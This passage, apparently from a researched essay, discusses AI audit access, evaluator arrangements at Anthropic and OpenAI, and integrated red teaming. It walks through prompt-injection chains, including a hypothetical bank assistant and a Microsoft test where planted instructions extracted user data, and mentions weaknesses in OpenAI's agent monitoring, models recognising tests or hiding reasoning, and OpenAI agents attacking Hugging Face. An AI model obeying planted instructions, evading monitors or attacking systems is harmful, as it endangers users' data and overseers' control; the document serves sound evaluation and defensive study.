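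The second step is hard to dispute, but it applies to white-box auditors too. Casper and colleagues reply that a thorough understanding of a model's computations could provide evidence that a failure doesn't exist, but acknowledge that researchers haven't yet achieved this for large models.

In one of their examples, an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the chatbot would be unlikely to treat the two differently. But a capable language model's activations will almost certainly encode a political view that the user has just stated, whether or not the model panders, so the auditor would learn little from a classifier's success.

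The evidence for the fourth step, which concerns how well the tools work, is mixed. Fine-tuning recovered hidden knowledge that prompting did not, but in AuditBench several internal tools did worse than well-chosen prompts.

The argument for outside-the-box access, such as access to the developer's code and training data, depends less on new science. Fine-tuning a model well can require settings that the developer spent weeks or months choosing, and an auditor with the developer's code can reuse them. An auditor who knows that an unrepresentative group of people wrote the training examples can look for the biases that group was likely to pass on. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found images of child sexual abuse that others had overlooked and that would have been hard to find by questioning a finished model.

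Casper and colleagues also warn that a weak audit can be worse than none if it persuades regulators and the public to stop looking for problems. They worry that early auditing practices will become rules. In 2021, while lobbying over the EU's draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

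### The case for black-box access as the minimum

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, consider what access regulators would need in order to check many different systems against the same rule. They compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's "skeleton" (its architecture and how its components fit together, without the weights) and the trained model.

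Models trained on the same data, or with the same procedure, can behave differently, so an auditor who studies only how a company made a model can't be sure how the released version behaves. Cen and Alur compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car, which doesn't explain the design but does test the actual car. They conclude that every auditor should have at least black-box access to the trained model.

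They also see practical advantages in black-box audits. Auditors don't need to see trade secrets, and they can test situations that haven't yet arisen. They can also use one standard test on systems with different designs and keep using it after a developer changes the architecture, which makes frequent audits cheaper.

Cen and Alur go too far when they say that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to a system's behaviour in practice. The results may not be faithful if the model recognises tests or has a planted trigger, or if the company gives the auditor a different version from the one it sells. Cen and Alur do list manipulation by developers as a problem for future research.

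Prompting a model doesn't show testers what its developer intended or whether the developer followed good practice. Around 2017, one objective in Facebook's news feed gave a "reaction", such as an angry face, five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation. Facebook didn't detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the training procedure could have questioned the weighting much earlier.

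### Who has to prove what

To decide when auditors need more than black-box access, Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. Let f be the system and g(f) the amount by which it exceeds a legal limit, so that f complies if g(f) ≤ 0. A regulator can presume either of two things:

- **Compliance.** The system passes unless the evidence shows that g(f) > 0.
- **Non-compliance.** The system fails unless the evidence shows that g(f) ≤ 0.

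Suppose a rule allows a hiring tool's selection rates for men and women to differ by at most 5 percentage points. An auditor tests 1,000 applications from each group, and the tool selects 50% of the men and 46% of the women. The standard error of the 4-point gap is:

√(0.50 × 0.50/1,000 + 0.46 × 0.54/1,000) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

The tool passes if the regulator presumes compliance and fails if it presumes non-compliance, because a measured gap of 4 points can't prove that the true gap is above 5, but a true gap above 5 could easily have produced this result. At the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 13,500 applications from each group to prove compliance if the measured gap stayed at 4 points.

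Whether auditors presume compliance or non-compliance affects how much evidence a company wants to provide. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools but doesn't specify which to presume. Cen and Alur point out that if auditors presume compliance, employers benefit from releasing as little data as possible, since a small sample rarely proves a breach. Presuming non-compliance gives employers a reason to release more.

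For a rule like this one, prompts may be enough, because the law concerns the outcomes of decisions and an auditor can estimate selection rates by sampling. A rule about the worst case is harder to check. One of Cen and Alur's examples requires that the greatest harm from any input in a set S stays below a limit η:

g(f) = max over x in S of harm(x) − η

An auditor can prove a breach with one bad answer, but can't prove compliance with any practical number of good answers unless S is small enough to test completely or the auditor can justify assumptions about the untested inputs. Otherwise, a developer that had to prove compliance would need other evidence, perhaps from inside the model or from its training records.

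### What the two papers dispute

Both papers treat queries as necessary but sometimes insufficient, though they disagree about what level of access should be the default. Cen and Alur cite Casper and colleagues on how deeper access can help a developer correct a fault.

Cen and Alur would start with black-box access and add more when a test requires it. They think access to the whole training process is often unnecessary, because auditors can't tailor a procedure to every system and still use it widely. Casper and colleagues would start with deep access for any audit that demands close scrutiny. A developer could object to a request that it thought would expose too much, and someone would decide the dispute.

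Each default suits some audits. A city checking hundreds of hiring tools against a limit on selection rates needs a cheap, uniform test. An auditor checking whether one powerful model has a hidden dangerous ability must look for behavior that may never appear in ordinary samples, but can tailor the work to that model. If that auditor started with prompts alone, they would have to argue for more access before knowing what to look for.

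### Leaks, trade secrets and staff time

Developers have real reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues describe how an attacker could steal evaluators' notes on bypassing a model's safeguards. A dishonest evaluator could use a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests to plan a cyberattack. Someone who sees only a model's next-word probabilities may be able to work out parts of its architecture. Evaluators who work for several developers could also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

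One reply is to give testers de facto white-box access through a controlled interface. A tester can ask the developer to fine-tune the model on certain examples and then study the result, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In another version, testers get complete access to a mock model and mock data, write their tests on those, and submit the tests for the developer to run on the real model and data.

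Designing such an interface is difficult. According to Casper and colleagues, sharing a small subset of the weights would probably be safe, but sharing the product of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the weights. The developer therefore has to consider both what the answers show directly and what a tester could calculate from them. Charnock and colleagues add that some privacy-preserving tools are still too slow for very large computations. Secure enclaves, protected areas for running code on private data, also need all parties to be online at once.

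Testers can instead work at the developer's offices, on its machines. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. On-site testers can work more flexibly than they could through an interface, but someone has to pay for their travel and supervise them.

Contracts and legal rules can also reduce the risk of leaks. Financial auditors sign confidentiality agreements, and American law restricts their conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues argue that similar rules could make an auditor no more likely to leak than an employee. Employees may be the greater risk, since rival developers regularly try to hire them. Developers already accept this kind of risk from their employees, but each auditor adds to the total.

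Evaluators' own security matters too. METR (2026), the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, reported two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried to reach internal data through an address METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security. A developer that keeps sensitive files on its own machines is less exposed to a break-in at its evaluator.

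Every safeguard takes the developer's staff time, and the people best able to help may be busy preparing the model for release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms, so that the two sides don't renegotiate every detail. This would save time, but someone would still have to answer the evaluators' technical questions.

### Model access, information and time

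Charnock and colleagues divide an evaluator's access into three parts: access to the model, information about it and time to test it. Model access ranges from none before release to full white-box access. They describe three levels of information disclosure on four subjects. The table gives examples.

| Subject | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Topics the developer excluded | Share of data with both harmless and dangerous uses | Detailed contents, and controlled searches of the data |
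| Deployment | System prompt and list of tools | Non-public settings for tools and data access | Full design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| Internal tests | Brief statements about the results | Methods, sample sizes and margins of error | Full reports and red-teaming transcripts |
| Safeguards | List of safeguards and known weaknesses | Error rates and design of filters | Direct access to filters and the data used to train refusals |

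Even a brief statement from a developer about its internal results can be useful. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. An evaluator who gets such an assurance learns that the company sees no conflict, but has to trust the company's reading of evidence the evaluator hasn't seen. With full reports, the evaluator could check how good the internal tests were.

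More information can also prevent false alarms. An evaluator who knows how the released product will limit a model's tools is less likely to report a danger that those limits remove.

How much testers can do with their access depends on how long they have it. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less before release. Charnock and colleagues say that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. A team with white-box access for three days might therefore learn less than a team with a chat window for two months. Starting earlier gives testers more time, but the developer may then change the model before release, and the results will describe an older version.

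Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels:

- **AL1** has black-box model access and minimal information. It might suit a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk.
- **AL2** has grey-box model access and substantial information. It might suit a release with a large jump in abilities.
- **AL3** has white-box model access and comprehensive information. It might suit a model whose release depends on the evaluators' results.

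Companies and evaluators can use the levels to describe an agreement briefly, but real agreements may not fit them. An evaluator could receive every internal test report but no access to activations, which would combine AL3 information with AL1 model access. A public statement should therefore describe each part of the agreement separately, even if it also gives a level.

### What European rules require

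The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to give external evaluators "appropriate" access. According to Charnock and colleagues, under the Code this may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", but the Code doesn't define what each involves. They match the three phrases to AL1, AL2 and AL3, in that order.

This mapping is Charnock and colleagues' interpretation. Oddly, it matches "best practice", which sounds like a high standard, to the lowest level. A company that gave evaluators a chat window and a few pages of documents could claim to follow best practice. Charnock and colleagues expect the standards to change, so methods they now call innovative may later become ordinary.

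The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, roughly four times what the evaluators of the two Claude models had.

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission's AI Office the legal power to evaluate a general-purpose model. The office may do so when the information it has requested from the company isn't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses access may be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

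Article 92 gives the Commission a power to insist on access that evaluators don't have under a voluntary agreement. A nonprofit that suspects a problem can't use that power itself. The article also doesn't specify whether "technical means" include access to activations or fine-tuning, so the Commission and the company have to settle how deep an evaluation can go.

### Anthropic's tiers and OpenAI's pilot

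In October 2026, Anthropic gave a team from METR access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this as a way to narrow the gap between what a company and its evaluators know about the company's systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

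METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three access tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier, where it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI tried a shorter arrangement with METR and Redwood Research, a pilot described in Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Each organisation sent one researcher. OpenAI accompanied them on site and lent them devices that never left the premises. The researchers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, and OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards.

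The table compares these arrangements with an earlier METR review of Anthropic's risk report.

| Arrangement | What evaluators could see | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's earlier review for Anthropic | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review |
| Anthropic, first tier | Material for a narrow investigation | Evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish |
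| Anthropic, second tier | More information than in the first tier | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which evaluators may publicly challenge |
| Anthropic, third tier | Much of what an employee on the risk team can see | Similar to the second tier |
| OpenAI's pilot, 21 July to 11 August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Evaluators could publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact |

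The pilot lasted 16 business days, which gave two people little time to learn a large company's code and then look for faults in it. The Code's 20-day figure is for tests of models, so it doesn't apply directly to a review of a monitoring system.

Excluding the architecture from the METR agreement may matter more than it seems. If a developer changed a model's architecture so that it did more of its reasoning without writing it down, an evaluator who judged the model's safety by reading its chain of thought would need to know. The METR team might notice the effects through other documents or by talking to staff, but Anthropic could withhold the explanation.

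### Who decides what the public can read

According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic set four conditions for evaluators of the most advanced models: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. Anthropic's first tier does not meet the last condition, because SecureBio needs approval to publish. Anthropic told Reuters it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the current review.

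METR's results from October and November show how the terms work in practice. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older terms. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but allowed its publication without redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

A METR team with much deeper access then studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the team's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers advance faster.

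The terms that looked stricter therefore led to the more complete publication. Jurkovic and colleagues had seen only one internal report, while the later team had seen far more that a competitor would want, which helps explain the difference. As evaluators get deeper access, more of their best evidence is likely to be secret, and readers have to rely more on the evaluators' judgement.

The announced terms also differ from those METR describes. In October, Anthropic said it could require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. For the November assessment, METR says Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The second rule gives Anthropic much more control, because nearly everything an employee can see inside a company is non-public.

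METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. In OpenAI's pilot, METR and Redwood had no such right. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but readers of the public summary can't tell whether OpenAI removed anything from it. The two organisations told Reuters that they expected greater transparency in future.

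Deep access also allowed METR to disagree with Anthropic on a specific point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR had seen a private version of the report and extensive other internal data, so Anthropic can't easily dismiss the disagreement as uninformed.

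### Independence and size

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. A fee from the developer would meet this standard only if the evaluator could afford to lose it. Companies should therefore disclose who pays for an evaluator's staff, computing and office space whenever they announce an agreement with one.

Even unpaid evaluators have a reason to avoid offending an AI company if they want to return next year. Experts told Reuters that they were concerned about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out the reviews. Cen and Alur distinguish external auditors, whom the company hires, from third-party auditors, such as regulators and journalists, whom it doesn't. A regulator could reduce the pressure on evaluators by choosing them itself or by guaranteeing them access for a set period.

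Before Anthropic announced the agreement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, allow timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews could be especially useful because documents contain only what employees chose to write down, and employees may be unwilling to describe a problem in front of a manager.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says METR's team is too small: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of examined process. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and some risks to go unreviewed. John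 Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomes the agreement as the kind of oversight people have been asking for, and hopes other developers will copy it.

Krell is right that six people can't check a whole company, but they may be able to answer a narrow question well. Readers might mistake a review of one risk for approval of everything the company does. Evaluators can make this less likely by listing the systems and documents they didn't examine, as well as those they did.

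Cotra (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" may be premature, because companies don't yet make standard safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and researchers don't have settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. AI evaluators have to work out the rules as they go, without the kind of established rules that financial auditors use to check a company's accounts.

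Cotra therefore wants the evidence to be public, since researchers can't develop good standards from private judgements. Anthropic replies that some of the evidence would help malicious actors or competitors. That is a good reason to withhold details of a working attack or a training method, but a weaker one to withhold how evaluators reached a conclusion. A developer could let evaluators publish their methods in full and remove only the sensitive results, so that other researchers could criticise the methods and try them on open-weight models.

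## Combining the threat models in one assessment

A bank that launches an AI assistant may pay one team to attack it through conversation, another to break into its servers, and a third to check whether it treats customers fairly. All three could do good work and still miss an attack in which text in a document causes the assistant to email a customer's data to a stranger. Supporters of integrated red teaming want one assessment to cover the model, the software around it and the people it affects.

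Their argument has three premises:

1. Attackers move between a model and its infrastructure, using whichever is weaker.
2. Each kind of test misses failures that another kind would find.
3. Results for the parts of a system don't add up to a result for the whole.

### Attackers who cross between model and infrastructure

Sinha and colleagues expect real attackers to cross between AI and ordinary software, and Microsoft's AI red team has done so in its own tests. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes one operation in which testers used prompts to discover a system's internal functions. They then planted instructions that made the model write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data.

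The summary of *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications*, a 2024 BlueHat India talk on the same team's work, ranks traditional security failures above prompt injection. Its examples include login credentials left in the source code of a Copilot product and a jailbreak that let testers run code. *Cascade* (2026) describes chains of attacks on algorithms, software and hardware, including one that succeeded despite the system's guardrails.

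These examples come from testers and researchers, so they show that attackers could cross between model and infrastructure, but not how often criminals do. OpenAI's agents crossed between them in July 2026, when they attacked Hugging Face. Someone who only wants a chatbot to write an insult has no reason to attack the infrastructure. The premise that attackers will cross between the two is strongest for systems that read outside material and can act through tools.

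### What the blind spots justify

The premise about blind spots has the best evidence. Bullwinkel and colleagues found a video-processing application with an outdated component that could let an attacker reach internal systems by uploading a malicious file. Testers could have questioned the model for months without finding this flaw. Similarly, a scan of an employer's servers wouldn't show that its hiring model favours one sex.

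However, a company can cover both blind spots by hiring two firms that never speak to each other. The blind spots are therefore a reason to use several kinds of test, but not necessarily to combine them in one assessment. The case for combining them depends mainly on whether adding up the results of separate tests gives the overall risk.

### An invented example: the bank's assistant

Sinha and colleagues cite work on dependable computing that found that individually safe components can form a vulnerable system, and that proper controls can make a secure system out of insecure components. Separate tests can therefore make a system look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

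Consider an invented bank whose assistant reads documents that customers send in, looks up accounts and sends messages. A fraudster hides an instruction in a document, telling the assistant to send another customer's details to an outside address. Three things have to go wrong:

- The assistant follows the hidden instruction, which happens 5% of the time.
- The bank's permissions fail to stop the action, which happens 20% of the time.
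- A filter on outgoing messages misses the data, which happens 50% of the time.

If each rate holds for the cases that get past the earlier stages, the chance that one attempt succeeds is:

0.05 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.005, or 0.5%

Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

The filter's 50% figure came from a fixed set of test messages. A fraudster who knows how the filter works might disguise the data so that it always gets through, which doubles the success rate per attempt to 1%. At 1,000 attempts this makes little difference, because the fraudster was almost certain to succeed anyway. At 100 attempts, it raises the chance of success from 39% to 63%.

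The table shows what separate teams would have told the bank.

| Team | Finding | What the team might assume |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The assistant resists 95% of hidden instructions | Permissions will stop most of the rest |
| Infrastructure | Permissions block 80% of forbidden actions | The assistant will rarely attempt one |
| Filtering | The filter catches half of the leaked data in a test set | Leaks will rarely get this far |
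| Fairness | The assistant gives men and women equally good advice | Attackers are another team's job |

The findings are all correct, but none of them measures the fraudster's chance of success. Each team may also call its own problem minor because it relies on a control that another team found to be weak. The fairness result doesn't belong in the multiplication, since bad advice harms customers whether or not anyone attacks the assistant.

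Multiplying the first three results instead of running a joint test could give the wrong answer. Suppose half of the hidden instructions imitate routine staff requests and half are crude commands. The assistant follows 10% of the imitations, and permissions fail to stop 40% of the actions they request. It never follows the crude commands, and permissions would stop every action those commands request.

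Teams that tested an equal mix would still report averages of 5% and 20%. But with a filter that misses half of the leaks, the true success rate for the mix is:

0.5 × 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 1%

A fraudster who sends only imitations succeeds 2% of the time, four times the rate the bank would calculate from the separate reports. The averages in those reports don't show that the assistant and the permissions are weak against the same instructions. If the permissions were instead best at stopping the instructions that the assistant followed, the calculation would overstate the danger.

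A joint test can also help the bank choose what to fix. In the original example, halving the rate at which the assistant follows hidden instructions would halve the risk per attempt. Tightening permissions so that they fail 2% of the time instead of 20% would cut the risk by 90%, and may be easier than retraining a model. Even with tighter permissions, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once, so the bank would still need to notice and block repeated attacks.

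### Three proposals for joining the work

Majumdar and colleagues, Sinha and colleagues, and Microsoft's red team all want testers to look beyond the model, but they would organise the work differently.

| Proposal | How it joins the work | Main strength | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majumdar and colleagues | Tests the model and the whole system, and passes findings between them | Can question a project before anyone builds it | Requires many departments to cooperate |
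| Sinha and colleagues | Treats AI red teaming as a branch of cyber red teaming | Uses established rules, tools and reporting | May give too little weight to harms without an attacker |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Has one team test for both safety and security | Draws on work with real products | Depends on staff that few companies have |

Majumdar and colleagues have the broadest aims. Their system-level team would start by asking whether a problem needs AI and what the system must never do. Its findings would set priorities for testing the model, and flaws found in the model would lead to another review of the system. At the bank, for example, a tester who found that the assistant obeys text in footnotes would tell the people testing permissions which actions to try.

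They also want threat models to cover behaviour that arises only when several agents interact, and monitoring to continue after launch. They acknowledge that coordinating all this would be difficult, that suitable tools don't yet exist, and that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer well to systems that behave unpredictably.

Sinha and colleagues are more confident about that transfer. They point out that cyber red teams have already adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected devices. They would add AI specialists to those teams or security specialists to AI teams. Before a test, the red team and its host would agree on the scope, the threat model, legal protection for the testers and who must report any flaws to others.

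Reporting flaws matters because different companies' models can share them. Sinha and colleagues describe how researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from its model. OpenAI fixed the flaw, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability, which better coordination might have prevented.

The opposing view is that AI needs its own disclosure centres and its own rewards for people who report flaws. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that many AI flaws have no known fix, whereas programmers can often correct ordinary software with a small change. They note that security teams have dealt with unfixable flaws before, including some in modern processors, by adding other layers of protection. The bank would do the same if it accepted that its assistant will sometimes obey a hidden instruction and restricted what the assistant can do.

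Microsoft's proposal draws on its red team's experience. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, the team had carried out 80 operations on 100 products since 2021. Most of the products were software built around a model, namely applications and features (45%), plugins (16%) and copilots (15%), and only 24% were models themselves.

The threat model used by Microsoft's red team covers both hostile and benign actors, such as a fraudster or a customer who asks an innocent question. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the possible harm and working backwards to the ways it could happen. A team that starts from a favourite attack may spend weeks demonstrating something that would harm no one. Microsoft's red team leaves benchmarking, which runs standard sets of questions, to partner teams.

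For most organisations, the most useful parts of these proposals are the exchange of findings that Majumdar and colleagues recommend, and Microsoft's habit of starting from the harm. An organisation can adopt both without merging teams. Agreeing on the rules in advance, as Sinha and colleagues propose, becomes more important when a test moves from a chat window to live systems.

### How tools and instructions limit a test

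A team can write a broad threat model and then narrow it by accident when it chooses software. CSET surveyed 23 AI red-teaming tools. Eighteen could test a model directly, and the other five only assisted testers, for example by generating prompts. Each tool works with certain kinds of system, input and attack, so it has a built-in threat model.

Some tools work like benchmarks. NVIDIA's Garak, for instance, runs ready-made tests that centre on prompt injection. Such tools are convenient and can run many tests at once, but they have the usual limits of fixed attacks. Other tools, such as AISI's Inspect, provide a framework for custom tests. Inspect can evaluate many kinds of AI system, but testers have to supply the data and write code. A team of employment lawyers without a programmer may therefore be limited to the threat models that a tool's makers anticipated.

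The choice of tool also affects who judges the results. More than half of the 18 testing tools used an AI model as a judge, and none explicitly provided for human scoring. CSET found nothing in the tools' documentation about how reliable the AI judges were. This is a particular problem for questions of fairness, on which informed people disagree.

The bank's fraudster can put text in a document but can't type into another customer's chat, so a tool that only sends chat messages would test the wrong route. A tool that attacks the model through documents would be closer, but it wouldn't test the permissions and the filter unless the testers connected it to the complete assistant. If the bank buys a tool before it writes a threat model, it will in practice adopt the threat model the tool was built for.

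Instructions to testers can have a similar effect. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took instructions from five real exercises and adapted each to three kinds of harm, described at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets. They had the same attacker model produce 100 attacks from each set and tried them on five open-weight models, 22,500 attacks in all.

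Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named either a broad area of harm or one specific harm than when they named something in between. They also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when the instructions defined the harm. The effects of examples and definitions are less certain because they appeared alongside other features in only five original texts. The attackers in the main experiment were all copies of one model, and people may react differently.

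The results still show that two teams with the same target and skills can report different success rates because their instructions differed. Feffer, Qian and colleagues conclude that testers should publish their instructions, since these limit which harms an exercise can find. This matters even more in a joint assessment, where one badly written brief could lead every specialist to miss the same harms.

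### A procedure for a joint assessment

The bank could begin by listing the harms it wants to prevent and who or what might cause each one. It would then give testers enough access to simulate each actor, plus any further access they need to find the cause of a failure.

| Harm | Cause | What the cause can reach | What the testers need |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's data leaves the bank | A fraudster who sends in documents | Text that the assistant reads | The complete assistant, and details of the filter |
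| The assistant deletes or changes records by mistake | The assistant, while helping an honest user | Its tools and credentials | A sealed copy of the bank's systems, and full logs |
| Some customers get worse advice | Ordinary use, with no attacker | Nothing beyond the normal service | Realistic questions from each group; activations, if available, to look for the cause |
| Someone alters the model | An employee or supplier | Servers, code and perhaps weights | An employee's credentials, design documents and the weights |

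The people who may be harmed should help write this list, because the bank's staff may not think of every way the assistant could fail them. Including harms without an attacker at this stage also keeps the security team from later treating them as optional.

Next, specialists would test the parts separately. This is the easiest way to find simple faults, such as an exposed password or a tool with unnecessary permissions. Sinha and colleagues say that cyber red teams use automated tools to clear such faults before trying anything more complicated, partly because real attackers also try the easy routes first.

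The bank would then test chains of failures, which requires the specialists to work together. They would start with a harm from the list and work backwards. For data to leave the bank, a message has to pass the filter, the permissions have to allow it, and something has to make the assistant write it. Each specialist can suggest how an attacker might get through one stage, and the team can try combining these suggestions.

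Rare chains take many attempts to measure. At the rates in the example, a test of 200 hidden instructions would produce one success on average, with a 37% chance of producing none. In a test of 2,000, the assistant would typically follow 100 instructions, of which 20 would get past the permissions and 10 would also get past the filter. Ten successes would put the true rate between about 0.2% and 0.9%, with 95% confidence.

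Testers can save effort by starting partway along the chain. They could collect the actions that the assistant attempted after following hidden instructions, then test many variations of them against the permissions. This measures how often permissions fail once the assistant has been fooled, which is the rate needed for the calculation. A standard list of forbidden actions could give a different rate, as the example with the imitated staff requests shows.

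Finally, the bank should report what the testers did as well as what they found. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, want every report to include at least four things:

- the resources the exercise used;
- whether it met goals set in advance;
- what the organisation did about the findings;
- any other evaluations of the same system.

They also want reports to name important risks that the testers knowingly left out. A joint report should add the access each specialist had and the instructions they followed. The bank's report might state, for example, that four people spent six weeks on the complete assistant, knew how the filter worked, tested only in English, and never tried to deceive staff. A reader could then see that the result provides no evidence about customers who write in Polish or a caller who talks an employee into resetting a password.

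The bank would need to repeat at least some of this work when it changes the system. Srivastava and colleagues say that red teaming should be repeated in cycles, especially after an application's structure changes. If the bank gives its assistant the power to make payments, for example, the old test of the model may still be useful, but the bank would need to re-examine every chain that ends in a tool.

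### Cost and diluted expertise

A joint assessment takes more planning than separate tests, and the specialists may have to wait for one another. Published figures don't show how much extra it costs. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, on systems including GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude 2, and found no complete account of what any of them cost.

Automation may reduce the work a combined assessment takes. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a Dreadnode tool that takes a goal in ordinary language, then plans and runs the attacks itself. It tests both generative AI and older systems, such as image classifiers, through one interface. Its makers, who have an interest in promoting it, say it cuts the work from weeks to hours. In their case study, about 85% of attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model succeeded, but a high success rate against one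 model doesn't show that the tool can find a sequence of steps that gets through a bank's permissions and filters.

Assessors can reduce the work by reserving joint tests for the worst harms. The bank may have hundreds of possible chains but only a few that end in stolen data or money. A small company may have no chain worth testing if its chatbot answers questions about opening hours and has no access to private data or tools.

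A merged team may also end up with generalists who know a little about activations, network security and discrimination law, but not enough about any of them. This is a good reason to keep specialists. Sinha and colleagues themselves recommend bringing in psychologists or sociologists for psychological and social harms, and chemists or virologists for weapons. Coordinators of a joint assessment need to understand what each specialist can contribute, but they don't need to do the specialists' work.

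### Ethical questions inside a security team

Security staff might also give ethical questions too little attention. Sinha and colleagues say that traditional cyber red teaming focuses mainly on harm to organisations, such as lost money or a damaged reputation. A team with that focus could rank a leak that embarrasses the bank above bad advice that causes poor customers to lose their homes. It might also look for one dramatic failure when it should measure how often a small one happens.

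Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the emphasis on disputed harms has taken attention away from risks the researchers consider unacceptable in any context, such as leaked private data. They sorted 104 research papers by the kind of risk studied. Of these, 69 studied risks where people could reasonably disagree about what counted as harmful, as with hate speech or violent images. Only 19 studied risks of the undisputed kind, and the rest covered both kinds or neither.

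Either subject could therefore get too little attention in a joint assessment. Giving each its own budget, its own measures and a person who can object to the final report would help prevent this. The team shouldn't combine the results into one score, because a strong defence against fraudsters doesn't make up for giving customers worse advice.

### Red teaming for show

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues argue that presenting red teaming as an answer to every possible risk verges on "security theater", which reassures people without making them much safer. All six exercises they studied found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Companies often didn't explain what they had fixed, so red teaming could become a stamp of approval even though outsiders couldn't tell whether the fixes were enough.

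The models in these cases date from 2023 or earlier, and companies may have done unpublished work. Releasing a model after red teaming doesn't prove that the exercise was for show, since the developer may have fixed the problem. In every case, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The exercises were useful for finding faults, but they gave the public little reason to believe that the developers had dealt with them.

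A company that announces an "integrated assessment" may appear to have checked everything, even if it spent two days on fairness and never tested its staff. It could make the assessment more credible by deciding beforehand which results would delay the launch, naming the person responsible for each repair, and having the testers repeat the successful attacks afterwards. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues point out that conflicts of interest may keep internal teams from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while external teams often lack the power to block it. Someone who can block the release therefore has to commit to acting on the results.

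### Separate teams with one threat model

An organisation can get much of the benefit without merging its teams. The teams would agree on one list of harms and actors, test their own parts, share their findings, and meet for a joint exercise on the most serious chains. Each would keep its own methods and managers. Because the teams would write their own instructions, they would be less likely to share a blind spot.

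*Two Approaches for Offensive Testing of AI Systems*, from the security company LevelBlue, similarly proposes dividing the testing into two stages. Testers would first study how an AI application is built and test its components, using design documents and help from the engineers. After the client had fixed the basic weaknesses, testers would imitate a realistic attacker and try to chain the remaining weaknesses together. If the client's security staff took part, the second stage would also show whether they notice the attack.

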